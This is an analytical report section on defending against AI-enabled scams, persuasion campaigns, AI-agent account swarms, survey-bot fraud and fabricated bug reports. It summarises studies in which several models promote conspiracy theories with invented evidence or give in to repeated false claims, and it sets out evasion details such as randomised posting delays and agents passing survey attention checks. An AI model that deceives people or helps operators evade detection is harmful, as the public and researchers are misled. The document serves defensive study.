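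A bank can also intervene without reading the victim's messages. It can see that a customer who has never bought cryptocurrency is about to send most of their savings to an exchange. A language model could help staff by summarising the customer's payments, comparing them with known frauds and suggesting questions to ask. The bank can then delay the payment while staff call the customer.

Recovery works best before scammers move the money on. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58 percent. In one case, scammers tricked a city government in Oregon into sending more than $6 million to an account the team had already frozen. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the money without anyone needing to detect a machine-written message.

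This kind of rescue is poorly suited to romance-baiting, because victims often don't complain until weeks after their first payment and cryptocurrency transfers are difficult to reverse. People aged 60 and over filed almost 17,000 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, but the recovery team handled only 64 such cases for that age group. Delaying the payment helps these victims much more than trying to recover it afterwards.

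Banks have more reason to delay payments if they have to cover the losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. They may also hold a suspicious payment for up to an extra 72 hours. But the reimbursement rules do not cover international payments or cryptocurrency, so a scammer can have the victim move money to the victim's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then send it on. Longer delays also affect honest customers, such as someone who needs to pay a deposit on a flat that day.

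Other defenders use bots to try to waste scammers' time. A bot pretends to be a lonely, wealthy target and keeps the conversation going for as long as possible. O2, a British phone company, said in 2024 that its voice bot, Daisy, had kept fraudsters on the phone for up to 40 minutes, but that figure doesn't show how much money anyone saved. The method should work best while scammers are people. If a worker can write to 30 targets and ten are bots, a third of the work is wasted. Once a model writes the scammer's messages too, each wasted conversation costs the gang very little. Bots could still collect the account numbers and cryptocurrency addresses that scammers send, which banks and exchanges could then block.

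### Cloned voices

Scammers can also use AI to imitate someone the victim already loves. In a distress scam, a grandparent gets a call from what sounds like a grandchild who has had an accident or needs bail money. Software can copy the grandchild's voice from recordings. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams in 2025, according to the FBI. The FBI includes these losses in its romance and confidence figures, and warns that synthetic voices and videos are getting easier to make and harder to detect.

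A defender who tries to detect a cloned voice is at a disadvantage. A frightened relative has a few seconds to judge the voice over a poor connection. A detector would have to monitor private calls, and because nearly all of them are genuine, most of its alarms would probably be false.

It is much easier to hang up and call the grandchild on a number the family already has. The scammer controls the incoming call but not the grandchild's phone, so the check works even if the voice is perfect. It can still fail if the victim is too frightened to hang up, if the grandchild doesn't answer, or if the scammer has taken over the grandchild's number. Calling another relative or agreeing on a family password beforehand helps in the last two cases.

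This check does not work against a romance scammer, because the victim has no earlier number to call and no relative who knows the person. A video call used to be a reasonable substitute. Gressel and colleagues found that scam operations now routinely use face-swapping software during short video calls, so a call is no longer good evidence that the person exists.

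## Political persuasion and coordinated fake accounts

A bank can delay a payment even after a scammer has won the victim's trust, but political persuasion often has no later step to block, because changing the person's opinion is the campaign's only goal. That leaves two main ways for language models to help, which are arguing people out of views that another model persuaded them to adopt and helping platforms find the fake accounts that spread the message.

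### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change the minds of people who believe in conspiracy theories had failed because they didn't answer each believer's own evidence. Many psychologists used to think that facts could hardly ever change these people's minds, because the beliefs meet a psychological need. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the evidence they gave for three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

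Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). It fell by 16.8 points more among those who had argued with the model than in the control group, and by 12.3 points more in a second experiment. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who argued with the model ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The effect had not measurably faded two months later. It was smaller, about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

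The exact figures are less certain than they seemed in 2024. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, since published in *Science*, Phelan reports that Costello and colleagues applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained faulty rows. In September 2026, they released corrected data with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a reduction of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The effect seems to have survived the correction, although the researchers did the reanalysis themselves.

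Conversations with a language model can also weaken false political beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had a model talk with Republicans who thought fraud had decided the 2020 American presidential election. Across two experiments with 1,802 people, the conversations reduced participants' confidence in their claims more than telling them they were wrong did. Those who had most strongly denied the result changed their minds the most.

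### Promoting conspiracy theories

A model that can argue against a conspiracy theory may be just as good at arguing for one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and a model tried to convince them either that it was true or that it was false. An automated check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

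The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference well within the range of chance. Participants thought the promoter's arguments were slightly better and that it had told them more they didn't know. The ordinary GPT-4o was just as willing to promote the theories and almost as persuasive. Later experiments produced much more varied results:

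| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Average change in belief | Share of its factual claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 85% | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
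| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

The instructions for the last four models explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory anyway, so people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. A developer can build a model that mostly refuses to argue for such theories but is still useful for debunking them. But an attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse, and the other three models in that experiment rarely refused.

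Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its debunking. Some of that drop came from conversations in which the model started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The model still increased belief in the theories on average, because it could mislead people with true statements, which a fact-checker examining each sentence would not catch. For example, it might describe a real secret experiment from the 1950s to someone who suspects a secret experiment today.

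### Information and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes models persuasive by having 19 of them argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The typical condition moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

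The amount of information mattered most. Models told to present facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. In phishing, by contrast, personal details make people much more likely to click. The difference is plausible because a phishing email only has to look as if it comes from someone the target knows.

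Models were often less accurate when they gave more information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when its instructions asked for information, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that Claude made half as many false claims as Grok but changed beliefs by about as much.

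Lying therefore gives a propagandist little advantage, but it doesn't make them much less persuasive either, because people can't check a dozen claims during a conversation. A propagandist also doesn't need a leading company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model write at least 12 versions of each reply and used another model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

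### Equal skill, unequal reach

Corrections worked very well in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. After the ordinary GPT-4o had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. If every target of a propaganda campaign received such a correction, models could undo most of the damage.

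But the researchers knew whom the model had misled and with what claims, and they could correct those claims within minutes. A real defender usually knows neither, especially if the persuasion happened in private messages. Suppose a campaign raises belief by 11.9 points and a correction lowers it by 15.4 points, as in the experiment, but the correction reaches only one target in ten. Average belief then remains 10.4 points above its starting level, which is 87 percent of the original increase. To return the average to its starting level, the correction would have to reach 77 percent of the targets, and they would all have to take it as seriously as the paid participants did.

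The attacker also chooses when to act, and a false story that appears two days before an election needs to last only two days. Models can at least respond quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied theories about events that were still developing. An earlier version of the study tested conversations with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Even with a fast response, someone still has to get believers to start the conversation.

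A campaign can try to make voters angrier about immigration or less interested in voting without making any false claim, which leaves a model nothing to correct. The model could argue the other side, but that would be counter-propaganda, and few people would want a platform or a government to decide when to use it.

The problem may be smaller than these experiments suggest, for several reasons. One is that truth did have an advantage in some respects. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16 percent of the debunking group changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of the promotion group. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues also had participants write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would have posted in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by no more than 9 points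 with any of the models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately suspect. However, the posts were only an exercise, and a propagandist with fake accounts doesn't need real people to post anything.

Limited attention may also make models less persuasive in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up long, detailed political conversations with a model outside a paid survey. Later experiments suggest that models lose much of their advantage when they can't write at length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly,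 while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. A fake account that posts two sentences at a time faces a similar limit, but the limited model still did about as well as elite debaters, and one operator can run thousands of such accounts.

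Most influence campaigns have also reached few people. In 2016, the Russian Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* but don't find it very reassuring. They point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that it depended on human workers, who are slow and expensive.

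### Finding networks of fake accounts

Schroeder and 21 colleagues expect people to build what they call malicious AI swarms. A swarm is a set of accounts run by AI agents that keep their identities over time and remember earlier exchanges. The agents pursue a common goal in different styles, adapt to the reactions they get, work across several platforms and need very little human supervision. A swarm could make an opinion look popular without persuading anyone by argument, and Schroeder and colleagues note that people often adjust their views to what others around them seem to think. Using a model to debunk a false claim would not show readers how many of the accounts making it belong to real people.

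Platforms usually try to detect coordinated fake accounts by looking for accounts that resemble one another more than independent people's accounts would. Similarities in timing, wording and technical details, such as shared devices or internet addresses, are especially useful.

Matching post times can reveal that two accounts are connected, but random delays can hide the connection. Suppose two accounts each post ten times a day. If they post at random moments, they will post in the same minute about twice a month by chance. If one program posts through both accounts at once, they will coincide 300 times a month, which is overwhelming evidence of a connection. But if the operator delays every post by a random time of up to three hours, they will coincide only three or four times a month. Two real people with similar habits, such as reading the news on the same train, could easily coincide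 that often.

Wording is no more reliable. Older networks could be detected because they copied the same text, but a model can write a thousand versions of one complaint, each in a different voice. Defenders can use a model to group posts by meaning, so that differently worded versions of one argument still end up together. But sincere supporters of a cause also make the same arguments, often in sudden bursts after a speech or a news report. As Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to distinguish a swarm from a genuine grassroots movement, and an attacker can train a swarm to behave like one. As with news articles, knowing that a machine wrote a post wouldn't show whether it was genuine.

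Technical details are harder to disguise with better writing. A platform can see the device, internet address and phone number behind an account, so an operator who creates a thousand accounts needs a plausible set for each. Attackers can rent these, but the cost grows with the number of accounts. These details seem to be the most promising signal for defenders, and they have little to do with language models. Outside researchers mostly lack access to them and can see only what accounts post.

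Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with outside audits. They prefer this to judging whether posts are true, which would require someone to rule on every political claim. They don't expect monitoring to catch everything, but aim to make campaigns more expensive and riskier to run. They also doubt that companies will do it voluntarily, because fake accounts raise the activity figures that advertising revenue depends on.

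They argue that well-meaning swarms could not cancel out malicious ones, because anger and fear spread more easily than careful argument, and honest campaigners can't impersonate people or exploit their emotions. The point about deception is persuasive. The point about what spreads is less so, because Costello and colleagues found that debunking changed what people were willing to post far more than promotion did. Both claims may be true, since a platform's ranking system can amplify an angry post that most users would never have written.

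The main weakness of the swarm argument is that it is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. The system they describe combines abilities that agents have shown separately, and nobody has yet measured such a system in an election.

### Campaigns that developers have found

The campaigns that AI companies have exposed look much less autonomous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes comment spam apparently from the Philippines and influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that people in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Setting up a respectable-looking institute is an old method of propaganda, and the model made it easier to supply the institute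 with material.

Some operators are moving towards automation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social networks and manage interactions there. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American arguments about AI. In 2025, Anthropic reported something closer to a swarm, a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake political accounts for clients and used Claude to decide when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

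Refusal has had some effect too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The person also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider effort against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI used the requests as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" operation.

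That case shows an advantage that only a model's developer has. A social network sees the finished posts, which may look ordinary, but the developer may also see the instructions, the invented biographies and the reports to the boss. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it looks for patterns in how people behave over time instead of judging single requests, which suits this kind of evidence. As with scams, the developer loses this advantage when operators use an open-weight model. Each developer also sees only part of the operation when operators use several companies' products, as one Chinese operator did in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

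The limited evidence on how many people these campaigns reach is mostly reassuring. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that OpenAI had rated none of the first influence operations it exposed above category 2 on a six-level scale of impact. None had attracted much interaction from real people, and some operators had accidentally posted the model's error messages. But these reports cover only campaigns that a company caught, and careless operators are the easiest to catch. The reports would not include a network that passed as a genuine movement, so they can't show that every campaign has failed.

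### Models as fact-checkers

Models can check claims far faster than people can, and under good conditions they do it well. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from their 2025 experiments, too many for any team of people to check. In a sample that professional fact-checkers also rated, the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A platform could use the same method on popular posts.

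The claims in that test concerned familiar political issues, on which reliable sources are easy to find, but new hoaxes are harder to check. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Several of them gave false information. Some of the errors came after Full Fact had published a correction, so a lack of fact-checks can't explain all of them. Such an answer may be worse than none for someone using a chatbot to settle a doubt, because it seems to confirm the hoax independently.

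Users can also sometimes get a model to agree with a false statement by repeating it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which users repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, throughout a conversation. The seven models agreed in between 0.08 and 12.3 percent of their replies, and some switched back and forth unpredictably. The lowest rate is excellent, but the highest is about one reply in eight, and the people most likely to keep insisting on a false claim are those who already believe it.

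Propagandists can also attack the fact-checker's sources. Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, which suggests that the operators mainly want AI companies to collect the articles as training data. A model that trains on these articles or finds them in a web search may treat a hundred copies of one story as a hundred independent sources. A fact-checking system could discount the copies, but they are harder to recognize when a language model has reworded each one.

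Platforms can combine models with human judgement by attaching context notes to misleading posts. On the social network X, volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes while leaving the ratings to people. This should help most with speed and with tedious research, such as finding the original source of a photograph. But notes still have to wait for ratings, and a false post may reach most of its eventual audience in that time.

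Fake accounts can also target the ratings. An operator who can build up accounts that seem to come from opposite political sides can have them all approve the same misleading note. Schroeder and colleagues see a similar weakness in their own proposal for "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and pool users' feedback as an early warning. A swarm could report its opponents and vouch for itself. Context notes therefore still depend on the platform's ability to keep fake accounts out.

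### Denying genuine evidence

Convincing fakes also help people who want to dismiss something real. A politician secretly recorded taking a bribe can now say that a machine made the recording. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. The politician can gain it without making a fake or using a language model, as long as people know that good fakes exist.

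This tactic works against people as well as recordings. Schroeder and colleagues warn that someone can discredit a genuine critic by calling them a bot. They also think some propagandists may welcome exposure, because news of a large fake network makes people doubt everyone else. When a platform accurately announces that it has removed 10,000 fake accounts, it also makes the politician's excuse more believable.

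Better detection helps less than one might expect. Suppose a detector recognises 95 percent of fake recordings and clears 99 percent of genuine ones, and it clears the recording of the bribe. A voter who had thought there was an even chance that the recording was fake should now put that chance at about 5 percent. A loyal supporter who had been 90 percent sure it was fake should rationally still put it at 31 percent. The politician can also say that this fake is one of the 5 percent it misses, or find another detector that gives a different result. And the detector's accuracy hardly matters if voters don't trust the company that built it.

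Proof of origin is often more convincing than a detector's result. Some cameras can digitally sign a picture when they take it, which later shows that nobody has altered the file. Other evidence can also help show that a recording is genuine, such as a second recording from another angle, a witness or a bank record of the payment. A model could help a journalist look for this evidence. But most genuine recordings have no signature, so a missing one doesn't prove that a recording is fake. A whistleblower may also have to remove identifying details from a file to stay anonymous, which makes it easier for the politician to call the recording a fake.

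## Fake survey respondents and mass submissions

People who run fake accounts can also use them to answer surveys. Researchers, companies and political campaigns often pay people a dollar or two to complete an online survey, usually through a panel, a company that keeps a list of willing respondents. Fraud on these panels predates language models. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry in which people trade advice on getting into paid surveys and buy and sell worker IDs. To exclude careless participants and simple bots, researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree" on one line of a long table.

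### A program that passes the checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, described a program that takes surveys by itself. It reads each page, transcribes any video and describes any images. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then answers as an invented person with a specified age, education, income, party and home state. The model also receives its earlier answers, so that later ones are consistent with them. The program can enter the answers with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing errors.

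Westwood gave the model 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each, with a new invented persona each time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also declined 97.7 percent of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. A survey cost about five cents to complete with the model, and a typical survey pays $1.50.

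A small number of fake answers can change the result of a close poll. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential election, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so adding 17 fake supporters of the other candidate reverses it. When Westwood told the model to favour one party, at least 97 percent of its answers supported that party's candidate, but the invented people still reported roughly the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked that mix would not have noticed the change.

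Fake answers can also distort research without anyone intending it. Westwood repeated a study of whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that isn't a democracy, with a language model answering instead of people. The model usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers supported the hypothesis by about 22 percentage points more than the original participants' answers did. Such answers would exaggerate an effect, whereas careless human answers mostly add noise, which tends to hide it.

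To save time, Westwood ran these experiments without the part of the program that imitates a mouse and keyboard. The 99.8 percent figure therefore reflects only the model's answers and does not show whether a survey company would have detected the program from how it entered them.

### Replies and new tests

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a well-run panel. An agent would have to open an account, build up a credible history and avoid checks that compare devices and behaviour across many surveys. They also complained that Westwood had withheld the code, though Westwood published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them. Someone would need those scripts to test the objection about panels. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a large panel company,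 and another used to advise it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents, on participants from seven online platforms and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well. The best detected inhuman typing, and others used instructions in transparent text that a program reads but a person doesn't see. Only 2.4 percent of the in-person participants failed any of the five. Every agent that worked alone failed at least one, unless its designer had seen the tests beforehand. Some of these were commercial agents with an improved version of Westwood's instructions, but none used Westwood's own typing simulator.

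Failure rates on the online platforms ranged from 6 percent on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41 percent on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. People at home can paste text or look things up, so these are not rates of AI agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a separate pilot on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer still spoils the data, but cannot submit thousands of answers an hour.

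Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from a designer who had full access to the tests. The four most effective tests never caught it. They give no result for the fifth, Google's reCAPTCHA, because the designer did not try to evade it. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. The researchers conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money. That is a good argument about financial fraud but not about political manipulation, since even 52 fake answers at $6.23 each would cost only about $324, plus the cost of the accounts.

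The price may not stay that high. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents. Three of them combined an open-weight model with free browser software, so the only cost per survey was electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. One kind of hidden instruction always caught the five agents that used the free software and caught none of the four closed commercial agents. Open-ended answers distinguished agents from people better than behaviour or ratings did. But the researchers had not trained any agent on real participants' answers, which a serious attacker could do.

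Attackers don't always take such care. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey that researchers opened in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. The jump made the attack obvious, but 17 extra answers in a poll of 1,600 would not stand out.

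### Why harder questions don't help

The successful tests mostly rely on how a program handles the page. If researchers have only the answers, the gap may be structural, because an ordinary person must be able to pass the test and a model that answers as well as an ordinary person will pass too. Harder questions exclude people before they exclude models, especially people with less education or a different first language, as Westwood warns. In some of the tests that Zhang and colleagues tried, more than 16 percent of the people in the room failed. Questions that are too hard for people don't work either, because a model can decline to answer them. Tests that rely only on answers get weaker as AI improves, since a more capable model can imitate a less capable person.

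The limit on text detectors applies here too. If the total variation distance between a model's answers and people's answers is 0.1, a test that wrongly excludes 2.4 percent of people can catch at most 12.4 percent of the fakes, however good the defender's own model is. Most survey answers are ticked boxes, which carry much less information than a news article. And because the survey asks for opinions, the researcher can't check whether an answer is correct.

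Current models may still be far from that limit. To test a new detector, *Just Be Human* (2026) copied the part of Westwood's program that chooses answers. It had to remove the option "I don't know" because 84 of the simulated participants used it at least once and none of the real ones did. But an attacker who had seen some real answers could make the same correction.

### Evidence from outside the answers

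Researchers can record typing and mouse movements, or add tasks that depend on human senses. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a test in which participants read a value hidden in a moving image. In a survey of 182 managers, 181 answered correctly, and the average time was about 11 seconds. Westwood's program examines one still from a video every three seconds, so it might miss something visible only in motion. But an attacker could write a tool for this test, and blind participants can't take it. All these signals also come from the participant's computer, which the attacker controls. They work as long as realistic imitation is expensive and attackers don't know what the researchers are measuring, which is why Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests.

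Recruiting people by post avoids the contest. If a country has 100 million home addresses and a pollster invites 5,000 at random, someone who controls 100 addresses has about a 1 in 200 chance of receiving an invitation. An invited person can still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, but that produces one bad response instead of hundreds. Westwood recommends address-based recruitment for research that needs highly reliable data. It is slower and more expensive than an online panel, so a student with a small budget may not be able to use it.

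An online panel could ask for proof of personhood, meaning evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account there. The simplest way to get it is to check passports or faces. In a more private design, a separate organisation verifies each person once and issues a digital credential, which the person's phone uses to make a different pseudonym for each website. The panel can then tell whether someone has already taken part, but it doesn't learn their name and can't match them with their accounts elsewhere.

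Even then, the organisation that checks identities holds documents or face scans that thieves could steal. People may also be less willing to answer questions about drug use or abortion after showing a passport. Others have no passport or suitable phone, and leaving them out can bias a survey more than the fraud would. If identity checks exclude a tenth of the population, and 70 percent of that tenth support a policy compared with 50 percent of everyone else, the survey would show 50 percent support when the true figure is 52. That is an error of two points, whereas the 17 fake answers in the earlier poll moved each candidate's share by only about half a point.

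Identity checks also don't show who fills in the questionnaire. A verified person can rent out an account, and the trade in worker numbers suggests that many would. The checks do make fraud more expensive, but how much more depends on how the panel chooses participants. If it invites 1,600 of its 100,000 members at random, an attacker needs about 1,060 accounts to expect 17 invitations. Renting them would cost $10,600, assuming $10 per account. If the first 1,600 members to respond can take part, 17 accounts may be enough, for $170. Neither sum would stop a government, but $10,600 would deter most people who fill in surveys for a dollar each.

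### False reports to software projects

Reports of software flaws are easier to check than opinions, because someone can run the program and see whether the flaw exists. Many companies and volunteer projects pay outsiders for such reports through programs called bug bounties. A fraudster can ask a model to invent a convincing flaw, send it to dozens of projects and hope that one pays.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In the talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, he described reports of flaws that didn't exist, some of which named functions that the model had made up. Fewer than one report in twenty was useful by the time the project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Some senders probably believed the model's output, so not every false report was fraud. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also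 knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

The reports then improved quickly. In March the project went back to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's later account, says the number of reports doubled again, 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, and nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the bounty removed the reward for fraudulent reports, but models also got better during these months, and the figures can't show how much each change contributed.

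Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, even though the reports had improved. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the reports were long and detailed. About five in six still did not lead to a confirmed vulnerability, and a detailed report takes longer to dismiss than one that cites a nonexistent function.

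### Papers on arXiv

Scientific papers are harder to check than software flaws, because a reader usually can't repeat the experiment. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before other scientists have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

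Most of these papers are not malicious. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the work meets its standards, and many researchers work faster with it. Others split one study into several thin papers, which wastes moderators' time but doesn't involve inventing results. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

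Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3 percent a month over the two years in which submissions doubled. One month is too little to judge the policy, and a limit that affects only the most prolific authors could make the work fairer without reducing the total much. telescoper (2026) notes that co-authors can get round the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies to the person who submits a paper. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that the policy ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have.

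arXiv also suspends authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked model output. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Software can look up references cheaply, but a fraudster can run the same software before submitting. The harder case is a paper with real references and invented patients. A model may notice impossible numbers in it, but if the numbers are plausible, nothing in the text shows that the trial never took place.

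### When a model's first reading is enough

A model could read submissions first and leave only the unclear ones to people. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how many it can settle. The following figures are assumptions for a volunteer software project:

- A fabricated report costs 10 cents to generate.
- A model's first reading, including an attempt to reproduce the flaw, costs $1.
- Human review takes two hours, worth $100.
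- Volunteers have time for 50 reviews a month. Twenty honest reports arrive and the model passes all of them on, which leaves time for 30 others.

| Fabricated reports the model cannot settle | Project's cost for each fabricated report | Fabricated reports that use up the volunteers' spare time | Cost of generating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no first reading) | $100 | 30 | $3 |
| 10% | $11 | 300 | $30 |
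| 1% | $2 | 3,000 | $300 |
| 0.1% | $1.10 | 30,000 | $3,000 |

The project always pays more than the sender, since even a perfect first reading costs ten times as much as a fabricated report. But a fraudster who wants money has to make a profit. Suppose that the bounty is $500 and that human reviewers wrongly accept 1 percent of the fabricated reports they see. Without a first reading, each fabricated report earns $5 on average. If the model leaves 10 percent of them unsettled for human reviewers, the average falls to 50 cents, which is still profitable. If it leaves 1 percent, each report earns 5 cents on average but costs 10 cents. Automated reading therefore makes this fraud unprofitable once the model can settle more than 98 percent of fabricated reports, provided that it doesn't also reject honest ones. The fraudster can try to raise the unsettled share by first testing reports on a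 similar model.

Someone who wants to exhaust the volunteers doesn't need to make a profit. Even with the model that leaves only 1 percent of reports unsettled, they can use up the volunteers' spare time for $300, and the project also has to pay $3,000 for the first readings. A $5 deposit, which the project returns to anyone who reports in good faith, raises the cost of the attack to about $15,300, and the lost deposits more than pay for the readings. The deposit would also make the bounty fraud slightly unprofitable, even without a first reading. But it could keep out a student who has found a real flaw and has no bank card.

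A quota burdens honest senders less, but it works only if accounts are hard to get. With a limit of two reports per account, sending 3,000 takes 1,500 accounts, which is easy if anyone can open one with a new email address. arXiv's quota is somewhat strengthened by a January 2026 rule that requires an established author to endorse each new author.

A first reading by a model saves less time on honest reports like those curl now receives, because many describe real flaws that someone has to repair. It also saves little time on papers with plausible invented data, because the model can't tell from the text whether the data are real, and often a human reviewer can't either. A journal would have to ask for evidence from outside the paper, such as the original patient records or confirmation from the hospital that the trial took place.

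## Finding and repairing software flaws

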